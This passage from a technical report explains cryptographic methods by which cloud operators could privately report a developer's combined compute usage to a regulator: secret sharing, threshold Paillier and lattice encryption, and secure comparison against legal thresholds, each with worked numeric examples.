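Instead of adding up the shares themselves, the operators can send them to two or three servers run by organisations they trust not to pool what they receive. With two servers, A could split its 310 into 7,204 for the first and 3,106 for the second. Suppose the first server receives 7,204, 4,517, 9,036, 2,385 and 1,259 from the five operators, and the second receives 3,106, 5,753, 1,204, 7,765 and 8,831. Keeping only the last four digits of each sum, the first server gets 4,401, the second gets 6,659, and the regulator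 adds the two to get 1,060.

Internet engineers are turning this method into a standard. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies how participants split their data into shares and how servers add them. The servers learn neither the individual figures nor the total, and one honest server is enough to keep the figures private. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies the messages for a system with two servers. Both documents are still drafts, but Firefox already collects some usage statistics this way. The browser splits each measurement into two shares and sends one to Divvi Up, a service run by a non-profit organisation, and the other to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla then combines the two partial sums.

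A regulator could take Mozilla's position, running one server itself and receiving the other's sum. In the example, it would see five random shares and the number 6,659, from which it could work out the total but nothing more. The operators would have to trust whoever runs the second server not to give the regulator their other shares. An auditing firm or a university might be suitable, and neither would need much equipment, because with five operators each server has only five numbers to add. *Heli* (Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make the second server's job light enough for a small non-profit. For ten million participants, that server does 8 milliseconds of computing per run after a one-time setup, while the main server does 84,000 seconds.

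One honest server is enough to keep each operator's figure private, but the total is guaranteed to be correct only if all the servers are honest. If the second server reported 6,559 instead of 6,659, the regulator would get 960, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that such a change would go undetected. The regulator also couldn't compute the total if a server went offline. With three servers and Shamir shares, any two could produce the total if the third failed, but they could also reconstruct every operator's figure.

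### What matters for five to ten companies

Phones drop out without warning, but operators are large companies that can keep a server running and that a regulator can contact. If a law required them to take part, the regulator could set a deadline and fine any operator that missed it. The protocol should therefore stop when a report is missing and name the operator that hasn't sent it, instead of calculating a total without it. If the operators used pairwise masks, they could also leave out the second mask and the shares of private keys, since nobody would need to rebuild a missing operator's masks. That would remove a good deal of software and the danger from late messages.

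This does give every operator a veto, and Shamir warned that any one member can paralyse a group that needs unanimous agreement to act. Fining an operator is reasonable if it is stalling, but not if it has gone bankrupt or suffered a cyberattack. Servers that store the shares as they arrive would help, because an operator's figure would stay in the sum whatever happened to the company afterwards.

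As in the phone protocols, the operators still need to check each other's public keys. Bonawitz and colleagues show that a server relaying unchecked keys can invent all of a phone's partners and work out that phone's data. A regulator that relayed keys between operators could do the same to A. Phones need an outside directory of keys to prevent this, but five companies can exchange and confirm their keys directly.

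The capacity for long vectors might also help a regulator hide from the operators which developer it is investigating. The regulator could ask every operator for figures on 500 developers, with a zero for each developer that the operator has never served. If the operators sent shares of all 500 figures to the servers, the servers could add them all but release only the total for the developer under investigation. The list would be 1/200 as long as the vectors that Bonawitz and colleagues tested in 2017.

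Sending shares to two or three servers seems to work better here than pairwise masking. With shares, operators can report on different days without coordinating with their competitors, and the regulator can wait until every figure is in. Pairwise masking always gives the regulator the exact total, 1,060, but the law may entitle it to know only that the total is over 1,000. Servers can keep calculating with the shares, so they can compare the total with the threshold before anyone sees it.

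## Adding up encrypted figures with a shared decryption key

An operator that sends shares of its figure to two servers has to trust the servers not to pool them. It could instead encrypt its figure before sending it. With homomorphic encryption, anyone can add up the encrypted figures without decrypting them, so only the total needs decrypting. The operators have to trust whoever holds the decryption key, so most designs split the key among several holders.

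### How multiplying ciphertexts adds the figures

The best-known scheme for encrypted sums is the one Pascal Paillier published in 1999. Its public key is a number N, the product of two large secret primes P and Q. Anyone who knows N can encrypt, but decrypting requires a secret key d, which nobody can feasibly calculate without P and Q. To encrypt a figure m, an operator picks a random number r and computes

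c = (1 + N)^m × r^N (mod N²).

The first factor, (1 + N)^m, encodes the figure m. It equals 1 + mN modulo N², because all the later terms of the expansion are multiples of N². Anyone could recover m from this factor alone by subtracting 1 and dividing by N, so encryption multiplies it by the random factor r^N to hide m.

Take P = 31 and Q = 37, so that N = 1,147 and N² = 1,315,609. Real keys use primes of about 300 digits, and the random numbers r are about as long as N, or some 600 digits, but small ones make the example easier to check:

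| Operator | Figure m | r | r^N mod N² | Ciphertext c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 2 | 418,566 | 347,452 |
| B | 270 | 3 | 606,904 | 858,097 |
| C | 240 | 5 | 399,254 | 1,064,514 |
| D | 150 | 7 | 1,040,140 | 97,306 |
| E | 90 | 11 | 510,056 | 287,538 |

Multiplying the five ciphertexts modulo N² gives 1,255,012. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the five first factors combine into (1 + N)^1,060, and the five random factors combine into another random factor. The product is therefore a valid encryption of 1,060, obtained without decrypting anything.

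The secret key has to remove the random factor and leave the other one alone. Friedman, Marmor and colleagues, in *Tiresias*, choose d to be a multiple of (P − 1)(Q − 1) that leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. Here (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 1,080, and d = 719 × 1,080 = 776,520. Raising any r^N to this power gives 1, while raising (1 + N)^m to it changes nothing. So

1,255,012^776,520 = 1,215,821 (mod N²),

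and (1,215,821 − 1) / 1,147 = 1,060.

The holder of d can also decrypt operator A's report. Raising 347,452 to the same power gives 355,571, and (355,571 − 1) / 1,147 = 310. If the regulator held the key, encryption would not hide the operators' figures from it. An outside key holder that received only the product from the regulator would see only the total, but a leak of the key or collusion between the key holder and the regulator would expose every report.

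### Decrypting together

Threshold decryption removes the single key holder by splitting d. (The word "threshold" here refers to the number of holders who must take part, not to a quantity of compute.) Suppose three holders have the random-looking pieces 301,245, 218,904 and 256,371, which add up to 776,520. Each raises the encrypted total to the power of its own piece and publishes the result, called a partial decryption:

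| Holder | Key share | Partial decryption of 1,255,012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301,245 | 541,912 |
| 2 | 218,904 | 823,519 |
| 3 | 256,371 | 756,253 |

The product of the three partial decryptions is 1,215,821 modulo N², the same number that the whole key produced. The holders never reassemble the key, so they can reuse their shares for the next sum.

Splitting d with Shamir's method instead lets any three of five holders decrypt. The coefficients for combining Shamir shares can be fractions. When holders 1, 2 and 4 take part, for example, holder 1's coefficient is 8/3. Nobody can calculate a fractional power modulo N² without knowing P and Q, so Friedman and colleagues multiply the exponents by n!, which is 120 for five holders, to make them whole numbers. Whoever combines the partial decryptions divides out the extra factors at the end.

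A trusted dealer could create the key by choosing the primes, handing out the shares and promising to keep no copies, but the scheme was meant to avoid relying on such a person. The holders can instead each choose secret random numbers whose sums serve as P and Q. They calculate N together without revealing either sum, test whether it is a product of exactly two primes, and start again if it isn't. Friedman and colleagues add a check that rejects about a fifth of the candidates that pass this test. The holders then derive their shares of d, again without anyone learning all of d. Generating the key this way is the most complicated part of the system, but they need to do it only once for each key.

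Holders could also cheat when they decrypt. In the example, holder 3 could multiply its partial decryption by (1 + N)^−100 and publish 585,350 instead of 756,253. The three numbers would then combine to give a total of 960, and nothing about the result would look wrong. So each holder has to prove that it used its real key share. During key generation, the holders agree on a public number g, and holder j publishes v_j = g^(d_j), where d_j is its share. When it later publishes a partial decryption b_j of the encrypted total c, the proof, in simplified form, runs as follows:

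1. The holder picks a very large random number s and sends g^s and c^s.
2. The verifier replies with a random number e.
3. The holder sends z = s − e × d_j.
4. The verifier confirms that g^z × v_j^e equals g^s and that c^z × b_j^e equals c^s.

An honest holder passes because the terms containing d_j cancel. The verifier does not learn d_j, since s hides it in z. A holder that altered b_j would fail unless it guessed e in advance. In practice, the holder computes e by hashing its own earlier messages. It cannot control the result, so it can publish the whole proof at once for anyone to check.

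Proofs of this kind used to be slow, or to depend on assumptions that few cryptographers had examined. Friedman and colleagues report that their protocol needs two slow calculations per proof, compared with 64 and 128 for two earlier protocols that also use standard assumptions. They also showed that anyone who could reliably forge a proof could factor N.

### Who should hold the shares

All five reports are encrypted with the same key, so any group that can decrypt the total can also decrypt each report, provided it has the ciphertexts. The choice of key holders therefore decides whom each operator has to trust:

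| Arrangement | Who could read every report | Who could block a result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | The regulator | The regulator |
| Any 3 of the 5 operators | Any three operators | Any three operators |
| All 5 operators | Only all five together | Any one operator |
| Regulator plus any 2 operators | The regulator with any two operators | The regulator, or any four operators |
| Regulator plus an independent body | Those two together | Either one |
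| Regulator, independent body and any 2 operators | Those four together | The regulator, the body, or any four operators |

If any three of the five operators can decrypt, A, B and C could secretly read D's and E's figures without the regulator, which is a poor arrangement for companies that worry mainly about their competitors. Requiring the regulator plus any two operators prevents this, because even all five operators can't decrypt anything without the regulator. To set this up, the holders first split the decryption key d into two pieces that add up to it. The regulator keeps one piece, and the operators divide the other with Shamir's method so that any two of them can use it. The operators can send their partial decryptions only to the regulator, which keeps its own private and so is the only one to learn the total.

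The regulator could still decrypt C's report with help from A and B. Honest key holders can prevent this by multiplying the five ciphertexts themselves and refusing to decrypt anything except the product. But two dishonest operators are enough to let the regulator decrypt a report, and it may have considerable influence over companies it oversees. Adding an independent body, such as an audit office, seems worth the extra party. An operator is safe whatever the others do only if every decryption needs its share, which also lets it block every result.

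### Lattice encryption and its noise

Lattice schemes are a newer family of homomorphic encryption. They hide a figure by adding small random errors, called noise, to equations that involve the secret key. The figure itself is scaled up so that rounding removes the noise after decryption. If the scale is 1,000, the five reports might decrypt to 310,012, 269,991, 240,020, 150,003 and 90,011. Their sum is 1,060,037, which rounds to 1,060 thousand. In most of these schemes a ciphertext has two parts, c₀ and c₁, and the key s satisfies

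c₀ + s × c₁ = scale × m + noise.

Christian Mouchet and colleagues described a multiparty version in 2021 in which creating a joint key is much easier than with Paillier, because nobody has to search for primes. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) explains that each party picks a secret key and calculates a public key from it, using a random polynomial that all the parties share. The joint public key is the sum of these public keys, and the matching secret key is the sum of the secret keys. To decrypt, each party multiplies c₁ by its secret key and publishes the result. Adding these results to c₀ gives the scaled total.

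Because c₁ is public, anyone could work out a party's secret key if it published that product exactly, so each party adds fresh noise first. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes attacks that recover the key from the noise left in decrypted results. The fresh noise must therefore be large enough to hide the old noise, a technique cryptographers call smudging. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows a guideline that sets the variance of the new noise at 2^λ times that of the old, where λ is the security level in bits. With λ = 128, the new noise is typically 2^64 times as large as the old. In the example, the scale of 1,000 would have to grow by a similar factor to keep the total readable.

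This makes the ciphertexts bigger. A ciphertext with enough room for the noise might consist of two polynomials, each with 8,192 coefficients of 218 bits, or about 450 kilobytes in total. The CKKS scheme works with approximate numbers, and heavy smudging can badly reduce its precision. A regulator comparing a total with a legal limit would do better with BFV, which gives exact whole numbers.

Letting a subset of the key holders decrypt is harder here than with Paillier. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) points out that the coefficients for combining Shamir shares also multiply the noise. A coefficient of 8/3 becomes a number about as large as the modulus, and the noise then swamps the total. A simple solution for five holders is to split the key separately for each of the ten possible groups of three, into pieces that add up to the key. Each holder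 then keeps six pieces. With hundreds of holders, there would be too many groups for this to work.

### What a quantum computer could read

Factoring N reveals the whole Paillier key, even when the key is split among several holders. A large quantum computer could do this, and estimates of how large it must be have fallen quickly. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number in eight hours would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced this to fewer than a million qubits, running for less than a week. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) estimates 2.66 days with a million qubits. Pappalardo's *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 3.14 days with only about 23,000 qubits of a special type, but assumes that one of the two main kinds of error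 never occurs. None of these estimates has been demonstrated on a real machine.

Anyone who keeps copies of the encrypted reports today could decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, and would see each operator's figure as well as the total. A usage figure from 2026 may have little commercial value by 2040, but it could still matter if the machine were built within five years. Changing the keys later would not protect reports already encrypted under the old ones. The operators could limit the danger by sending their ciphertexts only to the key holders, over connections that resist quantum attacks, and having the holders delete them afterwards. Lattice encryption appears to avoid the problem, since no known quantum algorithm breaks it.

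### Compared with masks

Encrypted sums cost more than the masked sums of the previous section, mainly because decrypting takes another round of messages:

| | Pairwise masks | Threshold Paillier | Multiparty lattice encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per sum, with 5 operators and 3 key holders | 5 (no key holders) | 11 | 11 |
| Size of one report | 16 bytes | 512 bytes | About 450 kilobytes |
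| If an operator never reports | The others must reveal masks | The other reports stay usable | The other reports stay usable |
| If a key holder is missing | Does not apply | Enough others can decrypt | Simplest version stops |

The 11 messages are five reports, three copies of the encrypted total sent to the key holders, and three partial decryptions sent back. Ahluwalia, Wilson and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation*, where rival industrial gas plants coordinate production without showing each other their schedules. They chose masks because their method repeats the sum many times before it reaches a plan, and any extra messages would be sent each time. A regulator that needs one total a quarter has much less reason to avoid extra messages.

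Computing time is not an obstacle either. Friedman and colleagues tested their protocol with a 2,048-bit N. With ten key holders, each holder took 152 milliseconds on a large cloud server to produce a partial decryption and its proof. Checking the proofs and combining the results took another 90 milliseconds. Without proofs, the two steps took 48 and 22 milliseconds. Each proof was about 1.6 kilobytes. Even with 1,000 key holders, the two steps together took less than 11 seconds.

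When the regulator hides its target in a long list, lattice encryption wastes less space because each ciphertext can hold thousands of figures. Paillier can also pack about 32 figures of 64 bits into one ciphertext, so a list of 500 developers would need only 16 ciphertexts, or 8 kilobytes. For plain sums, the best reason to choose lattice encryption is its resistance to quantum computers.

In return, threshold encryption provides a record that outsiders can check. An auditor with no key can multiply the signed reports, verify the proofs and confirm that the announced total is correct. With masked messages, an auditor cannot check whether an operator applied the right mask. The encrypted reports also stay valid if an operator disappears after sending one. As with masks, though, a total without E's report would be too low, so the key holders should refuse to decrypt until they have all five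 reports.

An auditable record has to last, which conflicts with the advice to delete Paillier ciphertexts. A regulator that wants a permanent record should probably use lattice encryption despite the size of its ciphertexts. Paillier would suit a regulator that needs only the total and can destroy the reports.

### The state of standards

No official standard yet specifies which of these schemes a regulator should use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun collecting candidates. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks teams for a full specification, open-source code, performance measurements and a list of relevant patents. Each threshold scheme must come with a proof that it withstands participants who break the protocol. The call is meant to gather reference material for later recommendations, so acceptance would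 not make a scheme a standard.

Teams must first present a preview of their plans. NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended in October 2026. The original deadline for complete packages was 19 October 2026, but NIST later put off setting dates until after the third round, and in late November its page still listed none. A first NIST report on the submissions was due around 2027.

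Five teams have proposed threshold versions of fully homomorphic encryption, which can calculate other functions as well as sums. One of them is PANTHERIA. *PANTHERIA Preview* (Polyakov, 2026) describes plans to add protection against cheating participants to three common lattice schemes, including BFV. Another team has submitted a scheme based on mathematical objects called class groups. Like Paillier, it is additively homomorphic, but it has smaller ciphertexts and needs no secret primes. A quantum computer could break both. None of the 60 entries has Paillier as its stated subject.

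The call specifies about 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. A 2,048-bit N offers about 112 bits by the estimates that Friedman and colleagues use, so a Paillier system would need a 3,072-bit N and ciphertexts of 768 bytes. NIST plans to stop allowing its quantum-vulnerable encryption standards by 2035. Paillier is also vulnerable to quantum computers, though it isn't one of those standards, so a regulator that adopted it now should expect to replace it within about a decade.

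## Revealing only whether the total passes the threshold

The protocols so far reveal the exact total, 1,060. If the law entitles the regulator to know only whether the total is over 1,000, the comparison has to happen before anyone sees the total. Comparing takes more work than adding, because each server can add its own shares alone but can't tell from them how large the total is.

Suppose two servers hold the shares 2,917 and 2,239, which add up to 1,060 modulo 4,096. If the second share were 2,139, the total would be only 960. Both shares are above 1,000 in either case, so comparing each share with a threshold of 1,000 doesn't show whether the total passes it. *Sharing The Secret* (2026), a paper on private monitoring, makes the general point that x may be larger than y even if every share of x is smaller than the matching share of y.

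### The millionaires' problem

Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) introduced the puzzle of the two millionaires and gave a first solution. Suppose Alice has 4 million, Bob has 7 million, and both know that neither has more than 10 million. Alice has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt numbers for her.

1. Bob picks a large random number x, encrypts it with Alice's key to get k, and sends her k − 6.
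2. Alice decrypts the ten numbers from k − 6 to k + 3. The seventh is k, so it decrypts to x, but all ten results look random to her and she can't tell which one Bob chose.
3. Alice divides each result by a prime number and keeps the remainder. She adds 1 to every remainder after the fourth, because she has 4 million, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
4. Bob looks at the seventh number. It is one more than the remainder of x, so Alice must have less than 7 million.

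Bob learns nothing from the other nine numbers, because he doesn't know what they were before Alice changed them. If Alice had sent the full results instead of remainders, he could have encrypted them to see which ones she had altered.

The amount of work is proportional to the largest possible fortune, so with 32-bit numbers, Alice would have to decrypt more than four billion values. Yao also showed that two parties can privately compute any function with work proportional to the number of logic gates in a circuit for it. A circuit that compares two numbers bit by bit needs only a few gates per bit, so later protocols work on bits.

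### Finding the sign of a shared number

The usual method is to subtract the total from the threshold and check whether the result is negative. The version below follows *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). It works modulo 4,096 (2^12), so every number has twelve bits. Numbers from 2,048 upwards represent negative values, with 4,095 representing −1, so the top bit gives the sign.

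The servers subtract the total from the threshold. The first calculates 1,000 − 2,917 and the second 0 − 2,239, which modulo 4,096 give 2,179 and 1,857. These are shares of −60, which appears as 4,036. Its top bit is 1, as it would be for any total over 1,000 and up to 3,048. Above that, this modulus is too small for the test to work.

The servers also hold shares of a mask, a random number that neither of them knows, say 1,500. They add these shares to their own and reveal the sum to each other, which is 5,536, or 1,440 modulo 4,096. Since the mask could have been any number, they learn nothing about the total from 1,440.

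**The servers remove the mask without revealing the result.** Subtracting 1,500 is the same as adding 2,596 modulo 4,096, so the servers need the top bit of 1,440 + 2,596. That bit is the exclusive or (XOR) of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three bits are the top bit of 1,440, which is 0; the top bit of 2,596, which is 1 but which the servers hold only as shares; and the carry from adding the lower eleven bits of each number.

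**Find the carry.** The lower eleven bits are worth 1,440 and 548. They produce a carry if their sum is at least 2,048, or in other words if 1,440 is greater than 1,499. The servers know 1,440 and hold a share of every bit of 1,499, which depends only on the mask and so can be prepared in advance. They then look for the highest bit where the two numbers differ:

| | Bits, highest first |
|---|---|
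| 1,440 (known to the servers) | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1,499 (shared) | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Do the bits differ? (shared) | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Any difference so far? (shared) | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

The last row changes from 0 to 1 at the fifth bit, where 1,440 has a 0, so 1,440 is the smaller number and there is no carry. The servers compute all this on shares, so they never see the last three rows or the answer.

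The XOR of 0, 1 and 0 is 1. Each server sends its share of this one bit to the regulator, which combines the shares and learns that the developer is over the threshold.

The servers can do almost all of this without exchanging messages. The exception is the last row of the table, where they have to combine secret bits with one another. *ORQ* (2025), which describes a system for analysing private data, uses the same row in its own comparison and builds it from XOR and AND gates. An XOR gate takes no communication, because each server can XOR its own shares. For an AND gate, the servers need three shared bits prepared in advance: random bits u and v, and their product uv. To multiply secret bits a and b, they reveal d = a ⊕ u and e = b ⊕ v, where ⊕ means XOR, and calculate

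ab = uv ⊕ dv ⊕ eu ⊕ de.

The random bits hide a and b, and since d and e are now public, each server can calculate its share of the result by itself. Every AND gate takes one exchange of messages, but the servers can handle many gates in the same exchange. If they arrange the gates as a tree, the eleven bits in the table take four exchanges.

Someone has to prepare the mask as both a number and a set of bits. Wang and colleagues leave this to a dealer that takes no further part. If the dealer told either server that the mask was 1,500, that server could work out the total, though not the operators' separate figures. Escudero, Ghosh and colleagues avoid the dealer in *Improved Primitives for MPC over Mixed Arithmetic-Binary Circuits*. Each server picks its own random number and distributes shares of both the number and its bits. The servers then add these numbers in both forms, so none of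 them knows the final mask.

### Garbled circuits

With two servers, one can instead encrypt a whole circuit and let the other run it. For each wire in the circuit, the first server picks two random 128-bit labels, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. Take an AND gate whose input wires have labels A₀, A₁ and B₀, B₁, and whose output wire has labels C₀ and C₁. The first server encrypts the right output label under each pair of input labels:

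| First input | Second input | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | C₀, locked with A₀ and B₀ |
| 0 | 1 | C₀, locked with A₀ and B₁ |
| 1 | 0 | C₀, locked with A₁ and B₀ |
| 1 | 1 | C₁, locked with A₁ and B₁ |

The first server shuffles the four entries and sends them to the second server, which has one label for each input and so can decrypt only one entry. The second server gets C₀ or C₁ and uses it as an input to the next gate, but can't determine which bit it stands for.

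To start, the second server needs labels for the input bits. The first server sends the labels for its own bits. For the second server's bits, the two servers use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver picks one of two messages without the sender learning which.

XOR gates can be free. If the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret value, the second server can XOR two input labels and get the right output label without a table. Kolesnikov, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *How to Combine Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuits*, designed a comparison circuit to take advantage of this. It starts with c = 0 and works from the lowest bit of x and y to the highest, replacing c each time with

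x ⊕ ((x ⊕ c) AND (y ⊕ c)).

If the two bits are equal, c stays the same, and otherwise it becomes the bit of x. At the end, c is 1 if x is greater than y. Each bit takes one AND gate and three XOR gates, so a 32-bit comparison has 32 AND gates and 96 XOR gates. Its size in bytes depends on how the first server garbles them:

| Method | Bits per AND gate | Bits per XOR gate | 32-bit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
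| Four entries for every gate | 512 | 512 | 8,192 bytes |
| Free XOR, three entries per AND gate | 384 | 0 | 1,536 bytes |
| Half-gates | 256 | 0 | 1,024 bytes |
| Sliced labels | 197 | 0 | 788 bytes |

*Two Halves Make a Whole* (Zahur, Rosulek and Evans, 2015) introduced the half-gates method and proved that no method of the kinds then known could use fewer than two entries per AND gate. *Three Halves Make a Whole?* (Rosulek and Roy) got below that limit by cutting the labels in half and treating the halves separately, which takes about 50% more hashing.

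Sending the input labels adds 512 bytes for the first server's own labels and, by a formula from Kolesnikov and colleagues, about 3 kilobytes for 32 oblivious transfers. The whole comparison still takes less than 5 kilobytes.

The servers in the example would feed their shares, 2,179 and 1,857, directly into a circuit that adds them and outputs only the top bit. They don't need a shared mask, and the circuit is no larger than the comparison circuit, because addition also needs one AND gate per bit. With 32 bits instead of twelve, operators could enter their figures in units of 10^18 FLOP, far finer than they can measure, and still represent totals up to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

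### Comparing encrypted bits, and splitting a function

If operators have encrypted their figures, as in the previous section, the key holders can compare the total without first turning it into shares. Ivan Damgård, Martin Geisler and Mikkel Krøigaard designed a protocol for this, in which one party knows x, another holds the decryption key, and the bits of m are encrypted. For each position i, the first party calculates under encryption

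cᵢ = xᵢ − mᵢ + 1 + (the number of higher positions where x and m differ).

One of these values is zero if m is greater than x, and none is zero otherwise. With x = 1,440 and m = 1,499, the zero is at the fifth bit from the top. The first party multiplies each encrypted value by a random number and shuffles the results, so the key holder can see whether there is a zero but not which bit it came from. To use this on an encrypted total, the parties first add a random mask and decrypt the sum. They then compare this known number with the bits of a secret one, as before.

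This takes more data than a garbled circuit. Kolesnikov and colleagues estimate that the protocol sends two ciphertexts per bit, or about 25 kilobytes for 32 bits with a 3,072-bit key. *A correction to "Efficient and Secure Comparison for On-Line Auctions"* (2008) is also worth reading before implementing the protocol, because in it the inventors fix a flaw that left the original encryption scheme insecure. *Practical and secure solutions for integer comparison* describes another protocol, which keeps the answer encrypted too, so that several key holders can decide together when to decrypt it.

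Function secret sharing splits a function, rather than a number, into pieces. A dealer picks the mask, 1,500, and makes two keys for the function "subtract 1,500 and report whether the result is negative". Neither key reveals the mask. The servers reveal the masked number, 1,440, as before, and each applies its key to get a share of the answer. This takes one round of messages. But Wang and colleagues note that efficient versions exist only for two or three parties, and Escudero and colleagues point out that the preparation is resource-intensive without a trusted dealer.

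| Method | Who computes | Rounds after preparation | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuit | Two servers | About two | Servers far apart, few comparisons |
| Shared bits | Any number of servers | Three to six for 32 bits | Three or more servers |
| Split function | Two or three servers | One | Many comparisons and a trusted dealer |
| Encrypted bits | Key holders and a helper | A few | Figures that operators have already encrypted |

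### Rounds, data and running time

Researchers have reduced the number of rounds since 2006, when a protocol that worked for any number of parties needed 44. By 2010 another needed three, but it assumed that most parties were honest and that all of them followed the protocol. Malten, Ugurbil and de Vega describe two newer designs in *More efficient comparison protocols for MPC*. For 32-bit numbers, the first takes three rounds if most parties are honest, and each party sends about 85 bytes during the comparison and 2.5 kilobytes in preparation. The second takes six rounds but needs less than half as much preparation data.

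Measured speeds depend heavily on the number of servers and on whether the protocol guards against cheating. Escudero and colleagues ran a million 63-bit comparisons at once on large Amazon cloud machines. The figures below include the preparation:

| Servers | Protection | Comparisons per second | Data per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, at most one dishonest | Semi-honest | 1,608,000 | 50 bytes |
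| Three, at most one dishonest | Malicious | 170,000 | 675 bytes |
| Two, at most one dishonest | Semi-honest | 276,000 | 4.9 kilobytes |
| Two, at most one dishonest | Malicious | 4,400 | 164 kilobytes |

Two servers can protect the operators as long as one is honest, while three servers need two honest ones to reach the speeds in the table. The two-server setup therefore has much more overhead per comparison, but even the entry with the most overhead requires sending only 164 kilobytes. For a regulator that asks about one developer each quarter, that overhead is no reason to rely on two of three servers being honest.

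The delay between servers matters more for a single comparison. If each round takes 100 milliseconds, six rounds take 0.6 seconds. Wang and colleagues tested one of their protocols on 10,000 comparisons of 32-bit numbers, using a simulated network and semi-honest parties. It took 0.27 seconds with a delay of 1 millisecond and 6.1 seconds with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Rabbit, a 2021 protocol that other researchers often use as a benchmark, took 0.75 and 13.3 seconds. Another protocol by Wang and colleagues needs only two rounds. With 61-bit numbers, it was up to 19 times as fast as Rabbit on small batches at the longer delay, but slower than Rabbit at the shorter delay.

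Older protocols and more specialised ones are also fast enough. Damgard, Geisler and Kroigard (2008), in *Homomorphic encryption and secure comparison*, reported that two parties could compare 16-bit numbers in 0.28 seconds using a 1,024-bit key, which is too short by today's standards. *Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison* (2025) describes a two-party protocol that sends 48 bytes for a 32-bit comparison, not counting data sent during preparation.

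Much of this research is for machine learning, where a neural network may need a huge number of comparisons for every input. *TAMI-MPC* (2026) proposes a way to speed up protocols that split numbers into blocks, compare the blocks by oblivious transfer and merge the results in a tree. Their bottleneck is generating the random data for the transfers. A regulator screening 500 developers would need only 500 comparisons, which even the slowest entry in the table could do in about a tenth of a second.

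### Who learns the answer

In Yao's protocol, Bob learns the answer first and tells Alice, so he could lie to her. Here, the servers should not learn the answer. When they work with shared bits, each ends up with a share of the answer that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the total is, and only the regulator receives both shares. With a garbled circuit, the second server ends up with a label it can't interpret and passes it to the regulator. The first server tells the regulator what each of the two possible labels means. The second server can't change the answer because it can't produce the other label.

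If the regulator runs one of the servers, the other server should send the regulator its share of the answer and receive nothing back. Operators don't need the answer, and they could trade on the news that a customer had crossed a legal threshold. The developer arguably does, since it may have to explain itself, but the regulator can tell the developer directly.

### Margins and bands

Allowing a 30% margin for measurement error, which lowers the limit from 1,000 to 770, adds no work for the servers, because they just subtract the total from 770 instead of 1,000. The drawback is that a developer could then receive a "yes" with a true total as low as 539 units.

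Testing against both ends of the margin, 770 and 1,430, would be more informative, since the regulator would need the developer's own calculation only for a total between them. The servers can reuse the same mask because they already know that the masked number for a threshold of 1,000 is 1,440. They lower it by 230 to 1,210 for a threshold of 770, and raise it by 430 to 1,870 for a threshold of 1,430. Adding 2,596 to 1,210 gives 3,806, whose top bit is 1, so the total is over 770. Adding 2,596 to 1,870 gives 370 modulo 4,096, whose top bit is 0, so the total is not over 1,430. The servers repeat only the search for the carry, and the regulator learns that the developer is in the middle band.

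If the regulator only wants to know whether a total is in the uncertain band, the servers can combine the two bits into one and reveal only that. In *SIM*, Yu, Lu and colleagues treat this kind of interval test as a basic operation and build ordinary comparisons from it. Each extra band narrows down the total, and a hundred bands would give the regulator almost the exact figure, so two limits seem enough.

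### A secret threshold

The legal thresholds are public, but a regulator might want to keep a lower screening limit secret so that developers can't plan around it. It can split the limit into shares, just as an operator splits its usage figure. For a limit of 1,000, it could send 3,300 to one server and 1,796 to the other. Each server subtracts its share of the total from its share of the limit. The results are 383 and 3,653, which again add up to 4,036. The rest of the protocol doesn't change.

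If the regulator keeps its threshold secret, nobody else can check which one it used. With a threshold of zero, it would learn whether the developer rents from these operators at all, and it could work out the exact total by asking repeatedly with different thresholds. An independent body should therefore approve and record each threshold, even if the operators never see it. Where the law already sets the threshold, making it public is safer.

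### A test on rate

If each operator applied Seferis and Fist's rate limit alone, they would miss a run that three operators shared equally over 18 months, even though the three together would supply about 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, twice the limit. If each operator also entered its current rate, the servers could add and compare the rates in the same way as the totals. The operators would have to measure at the same time, because adding peaks from different weeks could make several separate jobs look like one large run.

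The regulator could receive both answers or a single bit that is 1 if either limit has been passed. Combining them takes one more AND gate and reveals less. But a high total suggests that a model may already be over the threshold, while a high rate suggests that one may be approaching it. The regulator would respond differently in each case, so it has good reason to ask for both.

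## Matching one developer's accounts across operators

Adding A's 310 units to B's 270 makes sense only if both figures belong to the same customer. If the developer rents from D through a subsidiary and D searches only for the developer's own name, D will find nothing and enter zero. The total will then be 910 instead of 1,060, and the developer will appear to be under the threshold. Adding together the figures of two unrelated companies with similar names could have the opposite effect and make a company wrongly appear to be over it.

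When the regulator asks about one developer, it can prevent many of these mistakes by sending every operator the company's legal name, its registration number and the names of its known subsidiaries. Each operator's staff can then search their accounts for these identifiers. However, every operator learns whom the regulator is examining, unless the regulator hides the name in a long list.

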